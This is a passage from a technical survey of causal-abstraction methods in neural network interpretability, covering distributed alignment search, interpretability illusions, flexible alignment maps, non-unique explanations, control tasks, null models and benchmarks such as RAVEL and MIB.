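Class A has two natural states, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with totals of 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both total 0. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the three units become 0, 0 and 0.5. The network now answers A, entirely because of the third unit, which is 0 on all four natural states. Moving the altered state to the nearest point between the two natural class A states returns the total to 0, and the network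 no longer answers A.

Such a change can also go undetected if an experiment tests only one context. Grant and colleagues extend this network with a third class, C, whose score is the third unit plus a number from the context, minus 1. In the altered state above, classes A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks ties in favour of A. If the context number is 0, C scores −0.5 and the network outputs A, as the experimenter expects. If it is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins. Without the alteration, C would score −0.1 in that context and lose.

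Whether a departure is harmful also depends on what the experimenter claims. In the three-unit network, the natural state for the input 5 is (5, 0, 5). The state after the illusory swap, (3, 2, 1), differs from it by (−2, 2, −4). Applying the output weights to this difference gives 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. The difference is therefore harmless if the experimenter claims only that the altered state has the same effect on the output as the state for 5, but harmful if the claim is that the first two units normally carry the signal. Much of the disagreement about the illusion arises because some researchers take a successful swap as support for the first claim and others take it as support for the second.

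### Training swaps to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues try to keep swaps close to the natural range with an additional training objective, the Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss. For each swap, they collect natural states in which the high-level variables have the values that the swap should produce, and average them. The loss penalises the distance between this average and the altered state, as well as the angle between them:

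total loss = ε × CL loss + DAS loss

The weight ε controls how much closeness to the target matters. In the three-unit network, the target for a swap from 5 into 1 is (5, 0, 5). The squared distance from the target is 24 for the illusory direction, 16 for the third unit and 0 for (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which natural states vary. The loss would therefore be lowest for this last direction, although all three have the same IIA.

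Adding the CL loss to Boundless DAS on the price task brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA when ε was small. The existing dataset contained few suitable natural states, so the experiment required generating inputs with the right combinations of values. This limits the method in practice, because if two values never occur together in any input, there is no natural state to aim for.

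They also developed a version of the loss that applies only to the directions DAS has matched to high-level variables. They tested it on a small classifier with artificial states, each with two meaningful coordinates and 16 of random noise. Training with this loss instead of the usual DAS loss reduced the distance from natural states along the meaningful coordinates from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was almost the same, at 99.9% compared with 99.7%.

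With a separate classifier for each group of classes, an alignment learned on one group and tested on another had a higher IIA when trained with the CL loss than with the DAS loss. Across 30 training runs, a greater distance from natural states in training was correlated with a lower IIA on the new classes, and it accounted for 73% of the variation. The runs also used different losses, so this correlation doesn't show that distance itself lowered the IIA.

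Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss penalises harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and that even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway. They have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. They advise reporting how far altered states depart from natural ones in directions that later layers read, and repeating the swap in different contexts.

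## When many explanations pass the same test

DAS can only rotate a network state before copying part of it. Researchers chose this limit, although the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map (the function that translates network states into coordinates matched to the high-level variables). In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without the limit, the test rules out almost nothing. If a network solves a task, then for nearly any algorithm that also solves it, some alignment map makes every swap succeed.

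### How a map can make any algorithm fit

The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer is input-injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different states.
- Every layer is output-surjective, meaning that for each possible output, some state at that layer leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
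- The network answers every input correctly.

Most of these assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights are almost certainly input-injective. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token in their vocabulary.

The adding network from earlier shows how the proof works. Suppose that at some layer its state is different for each of the 1,000 inputs (*a*, *b*, *c*). We want to "show" that this layer holds T = *b* + *c* and that the network then adds *a*, regardless of what the network actually does.

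1. Label each state with T, *a* and *b*. The state for (1, 2, 3) gets the label (5, 1, 2), and the state for (4, 7, 9) gets (16, 4, 7). No two inputs share a label, because *c* = T − *b*.
2. Swap T from the second input into the first. The label becomes (16, 1, 2), and the explanation predicts an output of 1 + 16 = 17.
3. Translate the new label back into a state. No input has this label, since *c* would have to be 14, so the map can assign it any unused state. We choose one from which the later layers output 17.

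There are 19 × 10 × 10 = 1,900 possible labels, and 1,000 of them belong to real inputs. A swap that produces one of those 1,000 labels gives the right answer because the network adds correctly. For the other 900, output-surjectivity ensures that there are states with the outputs we need. The explanation then passes all million swaps, but only because the map does the addition that the explanation attributes to the network.

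The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer. In each layer, the spare coordinates keep enough information to recover all the earlier variables, as *a* and *b* do here.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but gradient descent might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiment with rotations and with reversible neural networks, which are invertible but non-linear. With rotations, the IIA for the equalities fell sharply in the last layer, much as in the original experiment. With a ten-layer reversible network, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. For the high-level model that stores only the first object's identity, the IIA stayed near 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network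 was too small to extract the identity, although the states seem to contain it.

They also tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. As the networks trained, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The results were more extreme for the IOI task in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The high-level model had one variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". Only the two largest models learn this task, but with random weights, models of every size reached 100% IIA. The fully trained versions of the two smallest models scored lower than their random versions, perhaps because small models' states become harder to tell apart late in training. With maps this flexible, the score seems to depend on how easily the map can distinguish the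 inputs, and to be weak evidence of what the model computes.

The 410-million-parameter model starts to do the task at around training step 3,000. The table shows how the score changed over its training.

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Reversible network, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, even with random weights |
| Reversible network, 4 layers | High from early on, with a dip at step 1,000 |
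| Reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, and is nearly perfect only at the end |

A model that can't do the task can still score 100%. It must fail whenever an input it gets wrong serves as both base and source, but these swaps are a tiny share of all pairs, and a random sample will contain few or none of them. If the IIA is well above the model's ordinary accuracy, the map is probably supplying part of the answer, so it is useful to compare the two. Sutter and colleagues note that even their rotations sometimes scored above the model's accuracy.

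### Restricting the map

These results leave researchers with the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if researchers also allow non-linear maps, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

How much we lose by allowing only linear maps depends on how often networks store variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes one clear case in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector gives the symbol and its length gives the position, so the vectors for the same symbol at two positions lie on the same line. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable of this kind. Language models do have features that need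 several dimensions, but an intervention can handle those by copying more than one coordinate after a rotation.

The benefit of using a rotation is that it can fail the test. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the search for a carry digit failed even on the pairs used to choose among three training runs. The selected rotation gave the exact counterfactual answer on 3.1% of those pairs in one version of the model and 9.4% in the other.

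Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who train probes faced the same problem years earlier, because a large probe can memorise the property it is supposed to find. They proposed limiting how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy at each level of complexity, and preferring probes with short descriptions. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate.

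*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) measured a similar trade-off in comparisons between neural networks and human behaviour. More flexible alignment predicted behaviour better but made it harder to tell rival models apart. One of the paper's recommendations is to choose inputs on which the rivals disagree most. The source input (4, 7, 9) served this purpose for the adding network. Choosing such inputs helps only if the map is too limited to fit whatever each rival predicts.

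### Linear maps can connect unrelated directions

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can also pass the test for the wrong reason, by joining two directions that are unrelated in the model. One is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some feature. The other is a steering direction, and moving along it changes the output. Their first example links the gender of a sentence's subject to the number of its verb. English has no such rule, since "the man" and "the woman" both take "is".

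Suppose a state has two coordinates. The first, *d*, is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The second, *s*, controls the verb, which is "is" when *s* is negative and "are" when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so *s* is −1.5 for all of them. The base, "the man", is (−1, −1.5), and the source, "the woman", is (1, −1.5).

Even an equal mixture of the two coordinates, the most effective single direction to copy, adds only 1 to each, giving (0, −0.5), and the verb is still "is". A general linear map can do more:

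1. Replace *s* with *w* = *s* − 2*d*. For the base, *w* = −1.5 + 2 = 0.5.
2. Copy *d* = 1 from the source and leave *w* alone.
3. Translate back with *s* = *w* + 2*d* = 2.5. The verb is now "are".

A number larger than 2 would push *s* further. It would also magnify small differences in *d* between subjects of the same gender. The theorem in *Parasite Features* therefore requires states of the same class to lie close together along the discriminative direction. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

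The illusions Makelov and colleagues described rely on a dormant direction, whereas a steering direction can be one the model uses all the time. English models need a direction for whether a verb is singular or plural, and the state after a swap may resemble an ordinary state for a plural subject. Checking whether a swap produces unnatural states may therefore miss the problem.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS uses. Each one rotates the state, applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and swaps one of them. In Pythia-1B, such a map made the subject's gender strongly control the verb's number. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

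The second example is more worrying because the hypothesis is sensible. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and it might use a variable for carrying the one. Earlier researchers had found no rotation that isolates this variable, but the more flexible map seemed to find it. For example, if the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, a successful swap changes the answer from 91 to 81. A reader could naturally conclude that the carry variable was there all along and that finding it only took a better map.

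Three further results suggest otherwise. First, in the two coordinates that the map uses, sums with and without a carry were clearly separated along one diagonal, but moving between these two groups left the answer unchanged. The answer changed by 10 only when moving along the other diagonal. In a control experiment on real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produces its own verb form.

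Deleting these coordinates also lowered the model's accuracy only slightly, from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% (± 0.13). Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other components may have compensated for the loss. Finally, the same method could make the presence of a carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no algorithm for addition would do.

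Swapping an input with itself exposes the gender map, because the model still outputs "is" after a feminine subject where the high-level model predicts "are". It can't expose the carry map, because Llama adds correctly. Background knowledge could also rule out only the gender map. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking hypotheses from linguistic theory, which would exclude a rule linking gender to verb number before anyone ran a swap, but nothing in arithmetic excludes a carry.

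### The reply from philosophy

Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the 2025 theorem, which they see as a new version of an old argument about computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states counts, then claims that a system implements a computation become trivial. David Chalmers replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The 2025 theorem is harder to answer because a relabelled network responds to swaps exactly as the algorithm does, and so meets this causal requirement.

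They accept the result for a minimal notion of implementation. Their example is a circuit for the hierarchical equality task with two internal parts, one that computes whether the first pair of objects matches and one that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Neither part computes whether the second pair matches, but that pair matches exactly when the two parts have the same value. A translation can therefore define "the second pair matches" as "the two parts agree", and the circuit then implements the algorithm that computes both equalities and compares them. To change only the first equality, an experimenter has to change one part and rewrite the function that the other part computes.

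Many people would say that this circuit doesn't really use that algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation. They argue that if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs, the translated algorithm would give us all the control we wanted. But we usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. For example, a child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces should also succeed with pairs of arrows if she has learned the general algorithm. An explanation that depends on an artificial translation is unlikely to support such predictions, but one that uses the system's own way of storing information might. They favour linear maps for the same reason, although they expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

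They also say that the artificial maps are hard to learn and that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to find them. Such networks did fail for the first object's identity, but the same kind of network found near-perfect maps for the equalities and for IOI, including in models with random weights.

Testing on new inputs does catch some bad maps. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained their IOI maps on one set of names and tested them on another, the IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned how to treat particular names. The usual random split didn't reveal this because its test sentences, though new, used names that also appeared in training.

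Without further assumptions, no finite test can show that an explanation holds on untested inputs. The forum discussion of *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* includes a simple construction. Given a model and an explanation that holds on the first *n* inputs, one can always build a second model that behaves identically on those inputs but breaks the explanation on input *n* + 1. Confidence about the next input therefore has to come from some belief about how trained networks tend to work.

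*Parasite Features* appeared a year after the reply and poses a harder problem for it. Both of the paper's maps worked on held-out examples, as expected, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns should also separate nouns that weren't used in the search. Such a map may therefore generalise well even though it doesn't reflect how the model works.

A more demanding test would be whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour without any swap. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues on the price task, in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the prices were in another currency. There is no obvious reason why a map that merely connects two unrelated directions would pass such a test.

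### Counting the explanations of a small network

Many explanations can pass the same test even without flexible maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways.

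The algorithm-first search started with a formula for XOR, such as "one or the other, but not both", and looked for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. For this network, the search used only two of the 56 formulas on the full list. Both passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons. This count leaves out any match that merely narrows the range of states another one covers.

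The circuit-first search looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then identified which logic gates each neuron could represent. It found 85 such circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

They then varied the number of neurons per hidden layer and also trained networks on other logic gates. The table gives the median number of explanations per network, among networks with at least one.

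| Search | 2 neurons per layer | 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits.

The small task probably explains part of this. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so apart from the noise added to the inputs, there are 16 ways to pair a base with a source, which gives a wrong explanation few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it stopped falling significantly after four gates. Richer behaviour therefore seems to rule out some explanations but still leave more than one.

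Larger networks also contain more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues examined only the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. These layers are as small as those of the XOR network, and they contained 3,209 circuits that performed the task. Any circuit for the earlier layers can be combined with each of these, so the whole network has at least as many.

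These counts mix two kinds of disagreement. Some of the explanations propose different algorithms, while others place the same algorithm in different neurons. The second kind can arise because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states, even exact agreement between two models under matching interventions doesn't show where in the network each high-level variable is.

### Whether different circuits are really different

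A large number of circuits matters less if they differ only in which redundant connections they keep. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target.

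They built separate sets of prompts from rarer and more common words, plus a control set that mixed them. For each set they ran a standard algorithm that removes connections between components as long as the output barely changes. They ran it three times for each combination of five sets and five models, which produced 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words looked different, and those for rare words were larger. One might conclude that the model copies rare words in its own special way. Three findings count against this:

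- Connections found only with one set of words also helped on the others.
- A core of connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters.
- Swapping internal states between prompts with rare and common words showed that the states were interchangeable.

Repeated runs on words of the same frequency also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the algorithm returns one of many equivalent circuits each time, and that small differences in the data affect which one.

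A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a real difference. The study therefore included small transformers trained on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to copy from the prompt or ignore it and give a memorised answer. In six models, deleting components had already shown that the two rules relied on different parts, and the circuit tests detected the difference. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect an advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so they may have missed smaller ones. The method also can't detect differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

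Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its selected components, including connections the search had rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. With so many extra connections, almost any circuit does well, so comparing circuits reveals little.

This is good evidence that different circuits need not mean different mechanisms, but it resolves less of the XOR problem than the title might suggest. Two circuits with a shared core and freely interchangeable states are probably doing the same thing, whereas two formulas for XOR describe different intermediate computations in the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares circuits and does not test rival algorithms for copying.

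### How unique an explanation has to be

One response is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. They read the DAS developers' reply to the illusion argument this way, since a direction that reliably changes the output is useful whether or not the model normally uses it. They also note a similar situation in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

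Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a broader pragmatism in 2025. They proposed choosing measurable tasks where success would help with an ultimate goal, and judging interpretability methods by their results on those tasks.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that this brings the problem back. Success on a test task is evidence of success at the real goal only if explanations that would fail in use could not do equally well on the test. For example, probes built on sparse autoencoder features have failed when the data changed. Joshi et al. think the training data had not determined which features would carry over.

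They ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in that set. In the adding network, swaps identify how a site affects the answer, but not whether the site stores *a* and *b* separately or as a sum.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to refusal, where a model declines harmful requests. If changing an internal state makes the model refuse, the experiment shows that this state can control refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't rule out other components that might control refusal equally well, or show that the same change will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

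A pilot study examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers go beyond their evidence. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported. That result depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. The study counted "encodes", for instance, as a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, but it acknowledges that many researchers use such words loosely.

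Identifiability always depends on assumptions, but some may be realistic. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction from data if the low-level system has a low-rank structure, as it may when many neurons do similar jobs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that some non-uniqueness is unavoidable, because every interpretation is given at some level of detail and one circuit has a different interpretation at each level. These interpretations need not conflict, just as a count of votes in each group doesn't conflict with a list of individual votes. The XOR results are a greater concern because those explanations compete at the same level of detail.

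How unique an explanation must be also depends on its use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier built on internal states works in any coordinates that keep the two classes linearly separable. Steering a model towards a concept requires finding the right subspace, but not the right axes inside it. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating its variable, because an edit based on an explanation that mixes it with another variable would change both.

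## Baselines, control tasks and networks with a known answer

An IIA of 90% is hard to judge without knowing what a false explanation would score under the same procedure. Researchers use controls to find out, but each control covers only some of the ways an explanation can be false.

| Control | False explanation it rules out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal size | Copying any part of the state this large would work | An effective direction that the model doesn't normally use |
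| Untrained network | The search would succeed in any network with this design | A trained network that solves the task with a different algorithm |
| Arbitrary labels (control task) | The search can tie any output to any input | An unused direction that pushes towards sensible outputs |
| Difference of means or probe direction | The effect exists only along a direction trained to change the output | Two features that always change together |
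| New templates and entities | The search memorised particular words or sentences | An unused direction that works on every input |
| Rival high-level model | The site holds something simpler, such as the source's answer | Any rival that nobody thought to test |

If a state has *d* numbers, a random subspace of *k* directions contains on average a fraction *k*/*d* of the squared distance between the base and source states. When a learned subspace takes up half the state, a random subspace of the same size also moves about half the squared distance, so it is hard to beat. A single random direction in a state of 4,096 numbers moves only about 1/4,096 of it, so almost any direction trained by gradient descent will do better. Untrained networks and arbitrary labels are tougher controls because the subspace is trained as much as in the real experiment.

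A trained network can score higher than an untrained one just because it can do the task, whatever algorithm it uses. Randomising a single component can be more informative. For example, Makelov and colleagues got their swap to work in an MLP with random weights.

The difference of means is the average state on inputs where a variable is true minus the average where it is false. It is a useful comparison for DAS because it isn't trained to change the output. It also has no component along a dormant direction, where the state doesn't vary and both averages are the same. If a DAS direction works and the difference of means has no effect, the DAS direction needs further checks. So does any learned part of the state that changes the output more than the whole state does.

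Testing a rival high-level model requires inputs for which the two explanations predict different outputs. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built such inputs for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the base question has options labeled A to D, and the fourth is correct. In the source question, the second option is correct and has the label X. If the site holds the position of the correct option, the model should output B after the intervention. If the site holds the source's answer, the model should output X. If the source also used the labels A to D, both explanations would predict B, and a perfect score would not distinguish them.

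### Control tasks

Arbitrary labels were first a test for probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as

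selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large one can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A probe on ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than one on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probe was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

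A weakness of the method is that a good control score may come partly from the model's states, since the random tags depend only on the word and the states contain the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this seems to matter. A probing method that the paper's other tests had ranked as the least able to learn the task by itself scored 74.5% on random tags. This was 19.8 points below its score on the real tags, a gap so small that selectivity would have made it look like the worst probe.

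A control task should therefore preserve whatever shortcut the experimenter is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will restore the right answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves this shortcut but removes any other link between states and labels. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a success above a failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on the real labels score higher than the control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

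The equivalent control task for a swap trains the search towards nonsensical counterfactual labels, as the CausalGym benchmark does with DAS. The gender experiment in *Parasite Features* is in effect such a control task. The flexible map succeeded at it, which is a reason to distrust the same kind of map when it finds a carry digit.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis involved many comparisons and no correction for their number, activity in parts of the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a harder version of the same problem, and that researchers should test every finding against a null model, a network known to lack the proposed mechanism.

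The proposed test runs the whole analysis again on *B* null networks, for example copies with new random weights, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1)

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The paper compares probes on trained networks with probes on 100 randomised networks for each of three tasks. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than its random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than theirs. The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from the states of Pythia-160M. The model's initial token vectors already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and adding random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model's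 final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The model therefore does add information about location, but a comparison with guessing alone would also have counted information that was already in the input.

There is a strong case for comparing swaps against null models, since researchers usually report IIA as a single number with no null and no margin of error. According to the paper, null models need not take much compute. That is true of probes but less so of DAS, because every null network needs its own search. The full DAS search over Gemma-2-2B that Chang and colleagues timed took 510 minutes, so 20 null networks would take about a week on the same hardware. The paper also lists a null that takes less compute, a random rotation of the residual stream, but it doesn't help here because DAS can learn to undo the rotation.

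Comparison with null models also can't show which of two explanations is better when both beat the null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem and says that swaps partly reduce it. In an OR circuit like the one described earlier, deleting A or B alone changes nothing, so an explanation with only A and one with only B both look complete. Swaps show that each unit can affect the output, so only the explanation that includes both units remains. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which swaps will distinguish the candidate explanations.

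### RAVEL

A swap is also a false success if it changes attributes other than the targeted one. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) guards against this with the score already described for HyperDAS, which averages success at changing the targeted attribute ("Cause") and at leaving the others alone ("Iso").

The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Some sources are ordinary sentences that mention an entity but contain no question about it, like "Tokyo is a large city". If copying activations from this sentence changes the model's answer about another city's continent to Asia, the swap can't just have carried over the source's answer, because there was no question to answer in the source.

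Huang and colleagues also test whether results generalise. In one version, they train on half the entities and test on new ones. In the other, they keep the same entities but test on new sentence templates. The table gives the scores for Llama2-7B.

| What the swap copies | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
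| Neurons chosen by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace trained on both requirements | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A swap that does nothing is a useful baseline for these scores. It fails on Cause but gets full marks on Iso, so it scores about 50. Compared with this baseline, copying the whole state scores lower, sparse autoencoder features score slightly lower, and ordinary DAS scores only about 7 points higher. The version of DAS trained on both requirements has a clearer lead, but it has the advantage of being trained on the measure that the benchmark uses. Each score is the best over 32 layers on the test data, which slightly favours every method.

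Low RAVEL scores may partly reflect the model rather than the method. Every supervised method had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. A city's country also determines its continent, so an intervention may be unable to change Paris's country to Japan in the model and leave its continent as Europe. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable, and treat this as information about how the model stores knowledge. But then a low score could mean either that the method is poor or that the model has no separate variable to find.

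### MIB and its shared task

MIB covers more tasks and ranks methods in two tracks. In the track for causal variables, the experimenters supply the high-level model, and each method has to find where the network holds one of that model's variables. The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. "Neurons" and "SAE" both use a search trained on swaps to choose which neurons or sparse autoencoder features to copy.

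| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of correct option, colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | 79 (96) | 56 (76) | 48 (57) | 43 (69) |
| Answer letter, colour questions, Gemma-2-2B | 95 (100) | 89 (100) | 76 (89) | 62 (100) |
| Position of correct option, science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (84) | 63 (65) | 64 (70) | 48 (64) |
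| Carry digit, Llama-3.1-8B | 52 (66) | 52 (64) | 41 (60) | 35 (46) |
| Carry digit, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (37) | 33 (45) | 32 (46) | 30 (36) |

In MIB's multiple-choice and city tasks, DAS has the highest average for every variable. Sparse autoencoder features mostly do worse than plain neurons, which surprised people who had hoped these features would be a network's natural units. Replacing the whole state scores 100% for the answer letter in some layer, as expected, because late in the network the state at the last token contains the source's answer. It does much worse on the position of the correct option, where MIB's pairs separate position from letter.

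The carry digit provides a useful negative result. The answer should change in three quarters of the pairs, so an intervention with no effect scores about 25%. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results no better than chance and see only faint signs of success in Llama. Either the models don't compute a carry digit or they store it in a form that none of these methods can isolate, and a benchmark built on ordinary models can't distinguish between these explanations.

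The other track evaluates methods for finding circuits. Its main measure is the gap between the full model's logit difference and the circuit's when only the chosen connections are kept, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. On IOI, random circuits score about 0.7 and the best methods score 0.04 or less. This wide margin shows only that the methods beat chance.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that three other teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores of several existing methods. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign when it resampled the data. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best entries lowered the gap from 0.03 to 0.02, so there was little left to gain. The resampling method did well on most tasks but had a gap of 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, compared with 0.09 for the best existing method.

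The only team that entered the track for causal variables made significant gains with two methods that use low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Such gains are hard to interpret, because a non-linear map can do part of the computation itself. MIB's private test data offer some protection. Their IOI sentences use names that don't occur in the public data, and the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained did badly on new names. Running the same methods on an untrained model would be a more direct check.

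### Networks with a known algorithm

In an ordinary model, nobody can check a method's answer against the truth, so some researchers build networks whose algorithm they know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program might count, for each number in a list, how many others are smaller. The experimenter knows which part of the transformer's state holds each variable because the compiler put it there.

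Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones because each variable has its own directions in the residual stream and there is no extra structure from training. A method that assumes one neuron per variable can succeed on a compiled network and fail on a network that mixes its variables.

Interchange intervention training, from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, gets closer to an ordinary network. It is DAS in reverse: the experimenter fixes the site in advance and changes the network's weights until the variable is there. In its simplest form, gradient descent minimises

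loss = error on ordinary inputs + error against the counterfactual label after a swap

If the second term reaches zero on every pair, the network passes the swap test by construction, but other parts of the network may still influence the answer. Rohan Gupta and colleagues dealt with this in InterpBench (2024), a set of small transformers with known circuits. Their training also swaps components outside the intended circuit and penalises any effect on the output.

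Mueller and colleagues trained a network with a known circuit for IOI and used it to check the methods in MIB. They measured how often a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Random scores got 0.44, near the expected 0.5, and the best method got 0.81. The method that measures each connection's effect exactly, by patching it, got only 0.28, worse than random, even though its circuits on GPT-2 small were among the closest to the full model's behaviour, with a gap of 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran this slow method on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, so it may misjudge the effect of changing several together. Whatever the cause, a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour need not contain the right connections.

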